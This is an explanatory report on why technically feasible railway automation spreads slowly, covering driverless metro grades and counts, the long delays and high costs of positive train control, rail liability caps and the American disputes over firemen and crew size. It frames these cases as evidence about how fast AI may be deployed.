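# Why Technically Easy Automation Stalls, and What That Means for the Pace of AI Deployment

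## What "technically easy" means, and how far trains are automated

Rails steer a train, so its driver only has to control the speed, stops and doors and watch the track ahead. Some passenger lines have automated all of these tasks since the early 1980s. Most trains still have a driver, even as some cars begin to operate without one. McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, reports that companies such as Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have taken the lead in automation on US roads, while almost every mass transit system in the country still requires an operator on board. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for transit automation, told McMurray that road vehicles ought to be "much harder to automate".

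Jesse Dunietz, a computer scientist, described the same puzzle in a 2018 essay for the magazine Undark. He pointed out that experiments with automated subways and freight trains go back at least to 1962, yet most trains still had people in the cab. He blamed social and economic pressures more than technology, and thought these pressures might keep cars and trucks from ever becoming fully autonomous.

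How fast AI models change ordinary work depends on the gap between what the models can do and what people use them for. Railways have had a similar gap for sixty years, and it is well documented. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first working use to general use. In this report, automation is technically easy when machines already do the task reliably in real operation, even if few operators use them. By this definition, running an enclosed metro without staff is technically easy, but running a passenger express without staff through open country, past level crossings and unfenced track, is not, at least not yet. Much confusion about driverless trains comes from treating the two as one task.

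### Grades of automation

The term "automatic train" covers three kinds of system. Automatic train protection supervises a human driver and brakes if the train is about to break a speed limit or pass a stop signal. Positive train control, which American law requires on many lines, is of this kind. Automatic train operation drives the train, accelerating and braking to keep to the timetable. ERTMS Users Group's *Automatic Train Operation* describes how European railways intend to combine the two, with protection supervising whoever or whatever drives the train. Unattended operation requires much more than driving, because with no staff on board the system must also watch the track, close the doors and react to smoke or a derailment.

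The industry uses a scale called the grade of automation (GoA) to classify who does which of these jobs. The table condenses the international standard IEC 62290-1, which Keevill (2017) reproduced for American transit managers in *Implications of Increasing Grade of Automation*.

| Grade | Keeps trains apart | Accelerates and brakes | Watches the track | Doors and departure | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
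| GoA 0, on sight | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 1, manual with protection | System | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 2, semi-automatic | System | System | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 3, driverless | System | System | System | Staff on board | Staff on board |
| GoA 4, unattended | System | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

Passengers have ridden GoA 2 trains since London's Victoria line opened in 1968, usually without noticing, because a driver still sits at the front, closes the doors and presses the button to leave. The big step comes at GoA 3, where the attendant may be anywhere on the train. Keevill explains that the operator must therefore either make hazards on the track very unlikely or install another way to detect them. GoA 4 trains have no attendant to walk passengers out if the train stalls.

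Even at GoA 4, staff in a control room can take over, so "driverless" means only that nobody on board drives the train. Ashley Nunes, a researcher at MIT, told Undark that his group had yet to find a safety-critical system without real-time human oversight.

### How much of the world's railway runs without staff

The standard count comes from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). According to its *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), 60 cities had at least one GoA 4 line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km and made up 14% of the world's metro lines and 11% of their length. The length of GoA 4 lines had grown by 75% in three years.

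That count is already out of date, mostly because of China. *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (roughly, "More and more Chinese cities use fully automatic driverless metros"), a Xinhua report by 毛 and 包 (2026), gives the national metro association's figures for 30 June 2026. China had 71 fully automatic lines with 2,074 km of route, 15.6% of its urban rail, and 1,925 km of that route ran at GoA 4. For the rest of the world, *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by the metro operator RATP Dev, gives regional figures for 2025 that add up to about 1,375 km. Adding China's GoA 4 route brings the total to about 3,300 km.

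The sum is rough, since counts differ even for a single year. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 km in 2023. The same study forecast that the world total would pass 3,400 km by 2030, which now looks likely to happen years early.

Driverless metros make up a tiny share of the world's railways. The International Union of Railways, UIC (2025), puts the world's track at 1.17 million km. UITP's 2,279 km is about 0.2% of that, and 3,300 km is still under 0.3%. The metro counts exclude freight lines, such as the hundreds of miles in Australia where the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains, but including those lines would still leave the share below 1%.

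Automation is much more common on new lines. In 2025, 73% of new rapid transit lines with no road crossings opened automated, according to *No Need to Wait*, a pamphlet from the Effective Transit Alliance, a New York group that wants its own city to do the same. RATP Dev says driverless running is increasingly the baseline choice for new metros. UITP's *Brownfield metro automations* says that converting an existing line is a much less obvious choice. The puzzle is therefore why most old metros and open railways still have drivers when new metros increasingly do not.

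### Harder than it looks, not worth it, or blocked

One explanation is that the task is harder than it looks. Running on a track simplifies steering, but it also means a train cannot swerve around obstacles. According to Pressman (2019), in *Autonomous Trains Are Ready to Roll*, a freight train needs a mile or more to stop, compared with 300 feet for a fast-moving car. A camera on a train therefore has to detect obstacles from much further away than a camera on a car.

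*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter et al., 2025) starts from the British requirement that a driver can see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, that is 220 to 440 metres. Hunter and colleagues trained a standard object detector on OSDaR23, an open set of German railway images, and tested it on pictures taken 400 metres from green signals. It produced no valid detection. This was a quick check, using data that other researchers had collected mainly for spotting obstacles at lower resolution, so it is better evidence of how limited the public data is than of what a rich company could build.

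In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) report the same shortage of pictures of people on the track. They hired amateur actors, including children and a person in a kangaroo costume, and filmed them from a locomotive at a German test centre. For safety, the locomotive always backed away from the actors, so none of the 12,205 frames shows a train approaching a person. The dataset also has no night scenes. A main-line train without staff would also have to detect that it had hit something, which is the subject of *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026).

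An engineering director at the English operator Govia Thameslink told Undark that he would far rather have a member of staff on a broken-down train than leave 1,300 or 1,700 passengers waiting for someone to arrive.

Driverless metros mostly avoid the vision problem by running in tunnels or on isolated track, where nothing on board needs to recognise a person. Tagiew and colleagues repeat the trade's nickname for them, "horizontal lifts". International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports that 85% of stations on automated lines had platform screen doors, the glass barriers that open only when a train is in place. A railway that cannot solve the vision problem can often pay for infrastructure that removes it.

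Another explanation is that the saving is too small. Dale Lewis, a former strategist at the American freight railway CSX, told Undark that seven two-person crews can already move up to 300 truckloads across the country, so automation would save little labour. Metros gain more, because without drivers they can run shorter trains more often. But Keevill warns that part of the saving is spent on station attendants, security and extra maintenance, and that where wages are low, the costs may outweigh the benefits.

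The remaining explanation is that institutions delay automation that works and would be profitable, whether through a contract, a regulator or a chain of separate owners.

These explanations can be tested because they lead to different predictions. If the task is too hard, machines should fail or keep needing human help even where the owner has money and permission to automate. If the saving is too small, owners who are free to automate should choose not to until wages rise or old equipment wears out. If institutions cause the delay, the same machine at the same price should spread faster where nobody can block it, and the delay should end when the rule or contract changes.

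### How institutions slow adoption

Institutional friction is a rule, contract, approval process, liability or coordination need that adds cost or delay, or gives someone the power to refuse.

Labour agreements hold back automation mostly by letting unions refuse changes. Lewis said that even an American railway with legal permission to run smaller crews would have to negotiate with each union. Dunietz recalls that union pressure kept firemen, who fed the boilers of steam locomotives, as mandatory crew for more than two decades after diesel engines had made their job unnecessary. When the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator, asked for public comment on automation in 2018, it got 3,400 replies, and Pressman reports that 99% opposed it.

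Certification, a regulator's formal finding that a system meets a safety standard, adds delay and cost. Hunter and colleagues note that the European railway safety standards contain no concrete route for approving machine-learning components in train control. This gap is institutional, but it is hard to classify because it exists partly for a technical reason: nobody has settled how to prove such a component safe. Approval rules can also affect design. European law offers a simpler path to a system whose "functions and interfaces" resemble those of the driver it replaces, so Tagiew and colleagues chose an ordinary camera, which is closer to a human eye than a laser scanner is.

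Liability adds cost, because without a driver the company may have to take all the blame for an accident. Public operators may face harsher criticism. David King, a planning scholar at Arizona State University, told McMurray that people tolerate failures in private industry that they do not accept from the state.

Coordination between owners adds delay. In Europe, main-line automatic driving is meant to work with a common protection system, the European Train Control System. Installing the system on a train brings no benefit on track that lacks it. According to EU Reporter's *EU railways* (2026), Luxembourg had the system on all its lines in 2025, Belgium on 90.3%, and Germany on 3.2%.

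Weak competition doesn't block automation by itself, but it removes the penalty for tolerating the other frictions. A city has one metro, so no rival can undercut its fares by running trains without drivers. This matters less for freight, because railways compete with trucks, which by Pressman's figures carried over $12 trillion of American cargo in 2017, against almost $700 billion by rail. Keevill adds that public agencies often fund construction and train operations from separate budgets, so the manager who would pay for automation may never see the savings.

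### An invented example

The following metro and all its figures are invented. It employs 300 drivers at $120,000 a year each, so removing them would save $36 million a year. Money saved later is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 5%, a steady yearly sum over 30 years is worth 15.37 times that sum today:

(1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 15.37

The saving is therefore worth about $553 million. If converting the line (a retrofit) costs $900 million, the project loses $347 million, so the metro keeps its drivers even though no union or regulator has opposed the change.

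If the signals and trains are due for replacement anyway, and going driverless adds only $300 million, the operator gains $253 million and recovers its money in a little over eight years. That fits UITP's claim, in International Railway Journal, that a conversion timed to the end of the old equipment's life can pay for itself within a decade. But if drivers cost $50,000 each, the saving falls to $231 million, and even the $300 million conversion would lose money.

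A ten-year wait for approval cuts the gain from $253 million to about $156 million at best, if both the spending and the saving move back ten years. If the operator has to buy the equipment now, while the signals are being replaced, but can't use it for ten years, the gain is about $40 million. If it waits until after the signals have been replaced, it may face the $900 million price, at which the project fails.

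A rule that keeps a member of staff on every train weakens the financial case for conversion more than the wait does. If the attendant costs as much as the driver did, the operator spends $300 million and saves nothing on wages. If the attendant costs only $80,000, the operator saves $12 million a year, worth about $184 million, and the conversion still loses money. Automatic trains can run closer together, and that better service might make up the difference.

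## Positive train control: fifty years from recommendation to full use

In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, asked the rail regulator to study a system that would stop a train when its driver made a mistake. Railways finished installing such a system, positive train control (PTC), in December 2020. PTC leaves the whole crew in the cab, and a drivers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, endorsed it before the Senate in 2007, according to *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016). Union resistance therefore cannot explain the fifty-year delay.

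### How the system stops a train

The seven largest freight railways all chose the same version of PTC, which covers most of the equipped network. This account of it follows *Positive Train Control* (2013), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

Before a train leaves, the railway's central computers, known as the back office, send the locomotive's computer a database of the track, the current speed restrictions and the train's movement authority, its permission to travel to a certain point. During the trip, the locomotive's computer works out its position by satellite, and radio units beside the track send it the position of the switches and the state of the signals ahead. It uses this information to keep recalculating a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still slow or stop in time. When the train gets close to that speed,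 a warning appears in the cab. If the driver does not brake before the safe stopping distance runs out, the computer applies the brakes.

A simplified calculation shows the shape of the braking curve. A train that slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*a* to stop from speed *v*. Suppose a loaded freight train can slow by 0.15 metres per second every second. From 50 mph it needs about 1,670 metres, just over a mile, to stop. It must be below 35 mph half a mile before a red signal to stop in time. Real systems also allow for gradients and add a margin for error. That margin can reduce capacity, because it makes the computer brake earlier than a skilled driver would. Roskind (2009), in *Positive Train Control Systems*, the regulator's economic analysis of its own rule, warned that PTC might reduce the number of trains a line could carry in the early years.

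Amtrak, the national passenger railway, uses a different version between Washington and Boston that locates trains using transponders in the track. Both versions are overlays, meaning that the old signals stay in place and trains can fall back on them if the new equipment fails. A standalone system would have moved the signals into the cab and removed the ones beside the track, but railways told GAO that an overlay gave them a better chance of meeting their deadline.

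The law requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a wrongly set switch. Most rail deaths have other causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2016) counts 7,695 American rail deaths from 2005 to 2014, only 75 of them passengers. Trespassers made up 58% of the deaths and people at road crossings 37%, and PTC does not protect either group.

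By January 2021, the safety board had investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883 (DiVito, 2021, *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation*). That is about six deaths a year since 1969, compared with roughly 770 rail deaths a year from all causes in the decade to 2014. The board does not investigate every collision, so its count is a minimum.

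### From Darien to Chatsworth

The idea was already old in 1970. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways, ordered 49 companies to fit automatic stopping or speed-control devices on about 5,000 miles of line. The equipment was expensive to maintain, and as passengers left the railways after the Second World War, the commission let companies remove much of it.

On 20 August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring more than forty. The safety board can only make recommendations, so it asked the Federal Railroad Administration to look into requiring automatic control. In the 1980s, when microprocessors and digital radio made a national system conceivable, freight railways and their suppliers wrote a common specification and ran pilots. Roskind judged the pilots fairly successful, but the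 companies never deployed the system widely, mainly because of the cost.

In 1997, after a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed eight people on a commuter train, the board went further and asked the regulator to require such a system on every line with passenger trains. The regulator declined in 1998, saying that the technology was expensive and that passenger operators could not become much safer unless the freight companies that owned most of the track invested too. It also feared cuts in train services and the "diversion of passengers to less safe forms of transportation".

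That last argument is sound in principle. If a safety rule raises fares or cuts trains, some people will drive instead, which is more dangerous. Whether it held for PTC depended on how much of the cost reached passengers, and public money could have covered some of it, as it later did. The regulator applied the same logic in the opposite direction in its next study, in 2004. According to Ellig and Horney, that study estimated that better rail service would draw freight off the roads and bring social benefits of $363 million to $699 million a year, partly through safer highways.

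The 2004 study estimated that PTC would bring $35 million to $96 million a year in direct safety benefits, while maintenance alone would cost $182 million or more, so the regulator still had no reason to impose PTC on safety grounds. The regulator told Congress that it expected PTC to become more affordable.

Meanwhile Amtrak had shown that the technology worked. The regulator ordered every company running trains between New Haven and Boston to equip its locomotives, and Amtrak installed its system there between 2000 and 2002. By the definition used here, this kind of automatic braking was then technically easy on a line that one company controlled. But nobody had yet built a system that worked across the tracks of dozens of companies, and a joint trial in Illinois aimed at a common standard had not produced a viable one.

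Two accidents led Congress to require PTC. In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch into a parked train and released at least 90 tons of chlorine gas, which killed nine people. Bills to require PTC followed, and both houses of Congress had passed versions by August 2008. Then, on 12 September 2008, the driver of a Metrolink commuter train at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, missed a red signal while texting and hit a Union Pacific freight train. The Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control* gives the toll as 25 dead and 102 passengers injured. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days after the crash. James Hall, a former chairman of the safety board, said it took a "tombstone mentality" to move Congress.

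The law required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains and on busy lines where the largest freight railways carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale.

### Why the mandate took twelve years

Congress set the deadline before much of the equipment existed. The railways had to develop more than 20 major components, fit them to about 18,000 locomotives and install some 38,000 trackside radio units. By the end of 2012 they had installed about a third of the trackside units and finished fewer than 1% of the locomotives. Most of the freight railways that GAO interviewed did not expect a final version of the back-office server until 2014. To save time, they took locomotives out of service twice, once to begin the installation and again when the software was ready, which raised the cost. One company found that components that had worked in the laboratory behaved differently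 on the track.

Only one of the four largest freight railways, BNSF, expected to meet the 2015 deadline, and it credited its years of work on PTC before the law. Amtrak, working alone on its Michigan line, took five years to go from first demonstrating its system in 1996 to putting it into service in 2001. Seven years was therefore optimistic for 37 companies to build systems that worked together, even without the permits and paperwork.

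Radio spectrum was a problem mainly for commuter railways. The data radios need frequencies in the 220 megahertz band. Freight railways had secured most of what they needed, but the Federal Communications Commission told commuter lines to buy theirs from existing licence holders. The commission maintained that enough was for sale. Commuter lines reported that it was hard to get, especially in big cities, and without it they could not test properly.

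The halt to tower building was a clear example of friction. The Federal Communications Commission asked railways to stop putting up radio antennas that had not been through environmental review, a process that includes notice to Native American tribes. The review had a legitimate purpose, but it was not designed for thousands of railway antennas at once, and rail officials told GAO that they had not foreseen the problem.

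Certification was slow because the regulator had few people to do it. A railway may not run PTC in normal service until the regulator has approved its safety plan. The regulator had ten specialists and one supervisor for all 37 railways, and expected to need six to nine months for each plan. The railways were likely to submit their plans at about the same time. *Positive Train Control* (Fleming 2019), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, mentions plans of up to 5,000 pages. In 2012 the regulator asked Congress for power to certify systems provisionally and to extend deadlines one railway at a time, and GAO supported the request.

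Commuter railways had the least money and the least control over when the system was installed. They depend on fares and public funds, which the recession had cut, and their trade association estimated their cost at $2 billion or more. Most run on track owned by Amtrak or a freight company, so they had to adopt the owner's system and wait for the owner to install it. The federal government eventually provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans to railways and other bodies.

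The last obstacle was interoperability, the ability of one company's trains to work with the system on another's track. The railway that owned the track (the host) and the one running trains on it (the tenant) had to equip the tenant's locomotives, agree on a schedule, and pass tests in the laboratory, in the field and then in regular service. In some versions of the system, the two companies also had to link their back offices so that a locomotive crossing the boundary would immediately receive the speed restrictions ahead. Fleming reports that by March 2019, after more than ten years, the railways had finished this work for 38 of the 227 host-tenant pairs, or 17%. Many companies had chosen to get their own systems running first, which was sensible for each of them but left the joint work until the end.

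By then, Congress had moved the deadline. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed at 106 mph on a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia, killing eight people. Five months later, and two months before the original deadline, Congress gave railways until the end of 2018. Those that had installed all the hardware and acquired their spectrum by then could get up to two more years. Only four railways had finished by the end of 2018, but nearly all the others met the conditions for an extension. Fines played a small part, as the regulator imposed less than $400,000 in total between 2017 and mid-2019. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles.

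People died because PTC was delayed. Sumwalt (2018), then the safety board's chairman, told a House committee that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents since the 2008 law, which killed 29 people and injured more than 500. Some of those people would have died under any realistic timetable. But at least eight people died after the original 2015 deadline: three at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, and five in South Carolina and Wyoming in 2018. Two of the eight died at Cayce, South Carolina, where an Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch into a freight train while the signals were off so that workers could install PTC.

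Europe faced the same coordination problem with the European Train Control System. Each country had its own equipment, so a locomotive that crossed borders needed several sets. The European Union set the standard and the targets, but national governments plan and pay for most of the work, and by 2025 Luxembourg had finished while Germany had barely begun. Germany also had less safety to gain, because its older national equipment already brakes a train that passes a red signal. In the United States, most of the required track had no such protection, one law applied to every company, and the large freight railways agreed on one design. Under a legal deadline, the American companies finished in twelve years, while Europe, with weaker pressure and less need, has taken longer.

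### The price

The regulator's 2009 analysis, written after Congress had already decided, compared the costs and safety benefits over 20 years. Roskind used two discount rates.

| Present value over 20 years | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Trackside equipment | $2.90 billion | $2.41 billion |
| Locomotive equipment | $1.61 billion | $1.39 billion |
| Central offices and development | $0.28 billion | $0.26 billion |
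| Maintenance | $8.41 billion | $5.48 billion |
| Total cost | $13.21 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Safety benefit | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |

The cost is about twenty times the benefit at either rate. At 3%, avoided deaths account for $269 million of the benefit. For PTC to break even on safety alone, the regulator would have had to value a life at nearly 48 times the figure it used. Roskind wrote that the costs would "far exceed the benefits" but that the law left the regulator no choice.

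He also thought buying and installing the equipment would most likely cost $5.5 billion, but by 2015 the largest freight railways and the commuter lines expected to spend more than $12.5 billion.

The case for PTC as an investment depended on business benefits. If railways linked it to their traffic planning, they could pace trains so that they didn't rush to a stop and then wait. Roskind calculated that a 5% fuel saving would be worth $437.5 million a year, almost ten times the yearly safety benefit. When he included better dispatching, more capacity and freight drawn off the roads, he thought PTC could pay for itself within 20 years at the lower discount rate and 25 at the higher. But the savings required additional, unproven systems that most railways were not planning to buy.

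The railways denied that PTC would bring business benefits. Roskind answered that several of them were developing it voluntarily, which suggested otherwise. Ellig and Horney, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is often sceptical of regulation, pointed out that this weakens the case for a mandate, because companies will buy PTC without a law if it is profitable. Both sides may be partly right. The 2004 study assumed that competition forces railways to pass about 80% of their productivity gains on to customers. If so, an investment can be worthwhile for the country but a poor one for the company that pays for it.

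Ellig and Horney mainly criticize Congress. They reviewed the hearings and committee reports that preceded the 2008 law and found no comparison of PTC with other ways to prevent human error, although the hearings included evidence that employee training had helped cut accidents from human error by 91% between 1978 and 2005. The hearings produced one cost estimate, $5 billion to $8 billion, from the head of BNSF. The committee reports added only the railways' figure of $6 billion to $8 billion and a Congressional Budget Office estimate of "at least a few billion dollars". Only one of the regulator's witnesses at the hearings mentioned the 2004 study.

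An older kind of automatic stop, dating from the early twentieth century, was a cheaper alternative. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line at Chatsworth lacked even this, reportedly in part because freight locomotives would have needed it too. The law's first rules were also poorly matched to the risk. In 2012 the regulator removed from the requirement about 10,000 miles of track that would no longer carry passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. This saved about $620 million at a 7% discount rate and gave up at most $27 million in safety benefits.

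The strongest reply is that the record of past accidents may understate the danger. Graniteville is a small town, and the same release of chlorine in a city could have killed far more than nine people. A benefit estimate based mostly on past accidents will miss a disaster of that kind, which has not happened. Congress could reasonably have paid extra to prevent one, though nothing in the hearings suggests that it considered how much extra to pay.

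Before 2008, the regulator and the railways had an economic reason to hold back. The need for coordination added to it, since no company could get the full benefit of PTC alone, but even a railway free to install PTC everywhere would mostly have lost money. After 2008, the delay came from unfinished technology, the need to link dozens of companies, and approvals. GAO did not measure how many years each added.

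### The cap on damages

If railways do not pay the full cost of an accident, they will spend too little on preventing it. Since 1997 a federal law has limited the total that victims of a single passenger rail accident can receive, initially to $200 million. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that Congress adopted the limit as part of a package to stabilise Amtrak, which was chronically short of money.

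Chatsworth was the first accident to exceed the $200 million cap on damages. Metrolink and Veolia, whose subsidiary employed the driver, paid the full amount, and Judge Peter Lichtman had to divide it among the victims. Their lawyers had asked for $320 million to $350 million, and the judge thought that separate trials might well have produced that much, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Without the cap, he would have awarded at least $264 million. Advocate's *Damage caps in the headlines* quotes him calling the task "judicial triage". One victim with economic losses of $2.5 million received $400,000, a lawyer told LAist. A year after the ruling, some victims were running out of money for long-term care, Claims Journal (2012) reported.

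The cap therefore reduced the damages owed by between a quarter and two fifths, which weakened the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an operator has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident with $350 million in damages. A device that removed the risk would be worth $3.5 million a year to the operator if it had to pay in full, but $2 million a year under a $200 million cap.

The liability cap on passenger accidents probably made little difference to PTC. The 2009 analysis counted deaths and injuries at their full value to society, no matter who would pay, and the costs were still about twenty times the benefits. Freight railways also held back, even though the cap would not apply to a chlorine release like the one at Graniteville. The cap could matter more for cheaper measures that are close to paying for themselves, such as an automatic stop on one dangerous stretch of single track.

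Congress raised the limit to $295 million after the Philadelphia derailment, which Amtrak settled for $265 million, according to WHYY's *Amtrak settles deadly Philadelphia derailment for $265 million*. In August 2026 the Department of Transportation raised it again, from $322.9 million to $401.9 million. Commuter railways must carry insurance up to the limit, and they had less than 30 days to find the extra cover. KellyAnne Gallagher, who heads their coalition, warned in Smart Cities Dive that a railway without it might have to stop running. The regulator's 1998 worry applies here too, because if fuller compensation for rail victims closes a train service, some of its passengers will travel by road instead.

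### Results since 2020

The system itself works reliably. *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026), which the regulator published in July 2026, is the fullest measurement. The researchers matched each fault in help-desk records from four freight railways to a type of failure, then modelled the delay it caused to the train and those behind it. PTC was active for 99.8% of the time that trains ran on equipped lines, up from 95.2% in the first phase of the project. PTC lowered average speed by 0.2%, or about 0.05 mph.

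PTC also stopped or delayed trains unnecessarily 183 times per million train-miles, or about once every 5,500 miles. The rate ranged from 126 to 464 across the four railways. Crew errors in using the system caused the most delay, and faulty locomotive equipment caused most of the time without protection. The records were incomplete, and at one railway more than 30% of the faults in early 2020 had no identified cause. Although the study is recent, its data end in October 2020, during the last months of PTC installation, so some of the faults may since have been fixed.

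PTC's effect on safety is harder to measure because collisions had already become rare. Main-line collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to 79 in 2005, 19 in 2015 and, provisionally, 4 in 2020, according to the regulator's figures cited by DiVito. Most of that fall came before PTC was in general use. Ronald Batory, who ran the Federal Railroad Administration when the railways finished implementing PTC, attributed it to better training, the certification of drivers and stricter operating practice, among other things. The 2020 figure also reflects the pandemic, when fewer trains ran. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026), written for the railways' trade association, reports that the train accident rate has fallen 31% since 2005, but that rate includes accidents PTC does not address, such as those caused by broken track.

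PTC protection still has gaps. It covers just over 40% of the American network. If it fails en route, a passenger train may continue at up to 59 mph on a line with ordinary block signals, and most freight trains at up to 49 mph. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed new rules for temporary outages because the agency had found the existing ones inadequate.

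A newer problem comes from how crews use PTC. When a train enters track that another train may occupy, it must run at restricted speed, which means slowly enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never above 20 mph. PTC then enforces only the 20 mph limit and does not detect a standing train or a wrongly set switch. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have broken the restricted-speed rules. One of them injured passengers and crew. The agency's preliminary finding is that overreliance on PTC often contributed, along with distraction and poor visibility. Some crews treated the speed PTC allowed as safe, though the safe speed on a dark curve might have been half that.

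Batory said in 2020 that PTC "does not take the place" of the people who run trains, but freight railways have argued that it makes a second crew member unnecessary.

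## The two-person crew rule on American freight trains

Most American freight trains have a crew of two, a driver (called the locomotive engineer) and a conductor, who is in charge of the train and its cars. Freight railways want the option of running trains with only the driver, and argue that PTC removes much of the need for a second person. Since June 2024, a federal rule has required large railways to justify running with one person before they do so. An earlier dispute over the fireman's job involved many of the same safety arguments and ended with the job being eliminated.

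### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

Diesel locomotives have no boiler fire for a fireman to feed. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* (Horowitz, c. 1960) reports that some of the first diesel passenger trains, in the early 1930s, ran long distances with only a driver in the cab. In 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, and the company agreed to put a fireman on its streamlined diesel trains. Other railroads signed similar agreements. A national agreement of 28 February 1937 then required a fireman on all main-line diesel passenger trains, and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels, which most diesels of the time already had.

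The agreement cost little at first, about $445,000 a year for some 700 extra firemen, by contemporary estimates. But it covered more locomotives as diesels replaced steam, and by 1959 the railways were complaining that this and other work rules wasted over $500 million a year.

Canada settled the question of firemen first. In 1956 Canadian Pacific proposed to drop them from diesel freight and yard locomotives, and after a strike in January 1957 a royal commission under R. L. Kellock examined the union's safety arguments. The union argued that firemen passed on hand signals, watched the track, dealt with mechanical faults and could relieve a sick driver. The commission found that crews could signal the driver directly, that the company had already stopped relying on crews for repairs, and that another crew member or an automatic control could stop the train if the driver collapsed. It also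 found that freight locomotives already had a second lookout in the head-end trainman, who sat on the same side of the cab as the fireman. Railways can't use that last argument today, because the trainman has gone too and the conductor is the only person left besides the driver.

The commission recommended a gradual phase-out on terms that the company had offered. Firemen hired before April 1953 could keep their jobs until they left, retired, died or were promoted, and nobody would replace them. Those hired in the next three years would get work as trainmen or yardmen where it existed. Anyone hired later would get only hiring preference over new applicants. About 2,475 firemen were affected, and Canadian Pacific expected to save $5.7 million in the first year and eventually $11.6 million a year. The union refused and struck in May 1958. The other rail unions did not back the strike, trains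 ran without firemen, and the union gave in after three days. Canadian National won the same principle in 1959.

American railways made the same demand that November. Negotiation and federal mediation failed, and on 28 August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration (National Mediation Board, 1964). Congress had never before required arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, according to a later emergency board on the same dispute (National Mediation Board, *PEB 177 Report*). On 26 November the arbitrators ruled, with both union members dissenting, that the railways could eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service (The Harvard Crimson, *The Railroads*, 1963).

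The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Engineers v. Chicago, R.I. & Pac. R. Co* (1966) that the 1963 law was a temporary measure and left state laws requiring full crews in force. The arbitration award expired, and in January 1970, 33 years after the national agreement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was still considering, in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* (1970), who had to be on a freight train.

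The fireman's job is a clear example of institutional friction. Diesel locomotives could run without firemen from the start, and eliminating the job promised large savings. The same union faced the same technology in Canada and the United States, but Canada began phasing out the job years earlier. The timing differed because the union had different leverage in each country and the two governments intervened differently.

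### From five people to two

The 1963 arbitrators left each railway and its unions to negotiate how many other people a train needed. A Canadian freight train of the late 1950s carried a driver, a fireman, a conductor and two trainmen, and American crews were about the same size. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the current rule. It cited the regulator's figures that crews averaged about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, and attributed the drop to new technology. No federal regulation set a minimum during those decades.

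Crews stopped shrinking at two people, at least on the large railways. According to Railway Age's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*, government lawyers told the court in 2024 that none of the Class I railways, the largest freight companies, ran one-person crews. Some smaller railways do.

The large railways still had two-person crews in 2024 before the federal rule existed, so the rule cannot explain them. Union contracts are the likelier reason. The large railways also kept their conductors between May 2019 and February 2021, when the regulator had declared that states could not set their own minimum crew sizes. That is a weak test, though, because the period was short and the railways did not finish installing PTC until December 2020, and a company cannot easily drop the conductor while it is still installing the system it would rely on instead.

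### Lac-Mégantic and the long road to a rule

In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave their homes. Within weeks the Federal Railroad Administration asked its advisory committee, which includes railways and unions, to study crew size.

It is unclear whether a second person would have prevented the disaster. Canadian investigators said they could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed, and the American regulator later blamed the crew member's failure to follow the rules. The other accident that shaped the debate happened at Casselton, North Dakota, where an oil train hit a derailed grain train. Its crew helped keep the fire from spreading. In 2016 the regulator reasoned that one person could not have done as much, but in 2019 it decided that one person with a well-planned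 emergency procedure could have.

The committee could not agree on a recommendation. In March 2016 the regulator proposed a two-person minimum anyway, with exceptions, but admitted that it could not provide "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It relied on the two accidents and six research reports on subjects such as fatigue, teamwork and mental workload. None of the reports compared the accident records of one-person and two-person crews.

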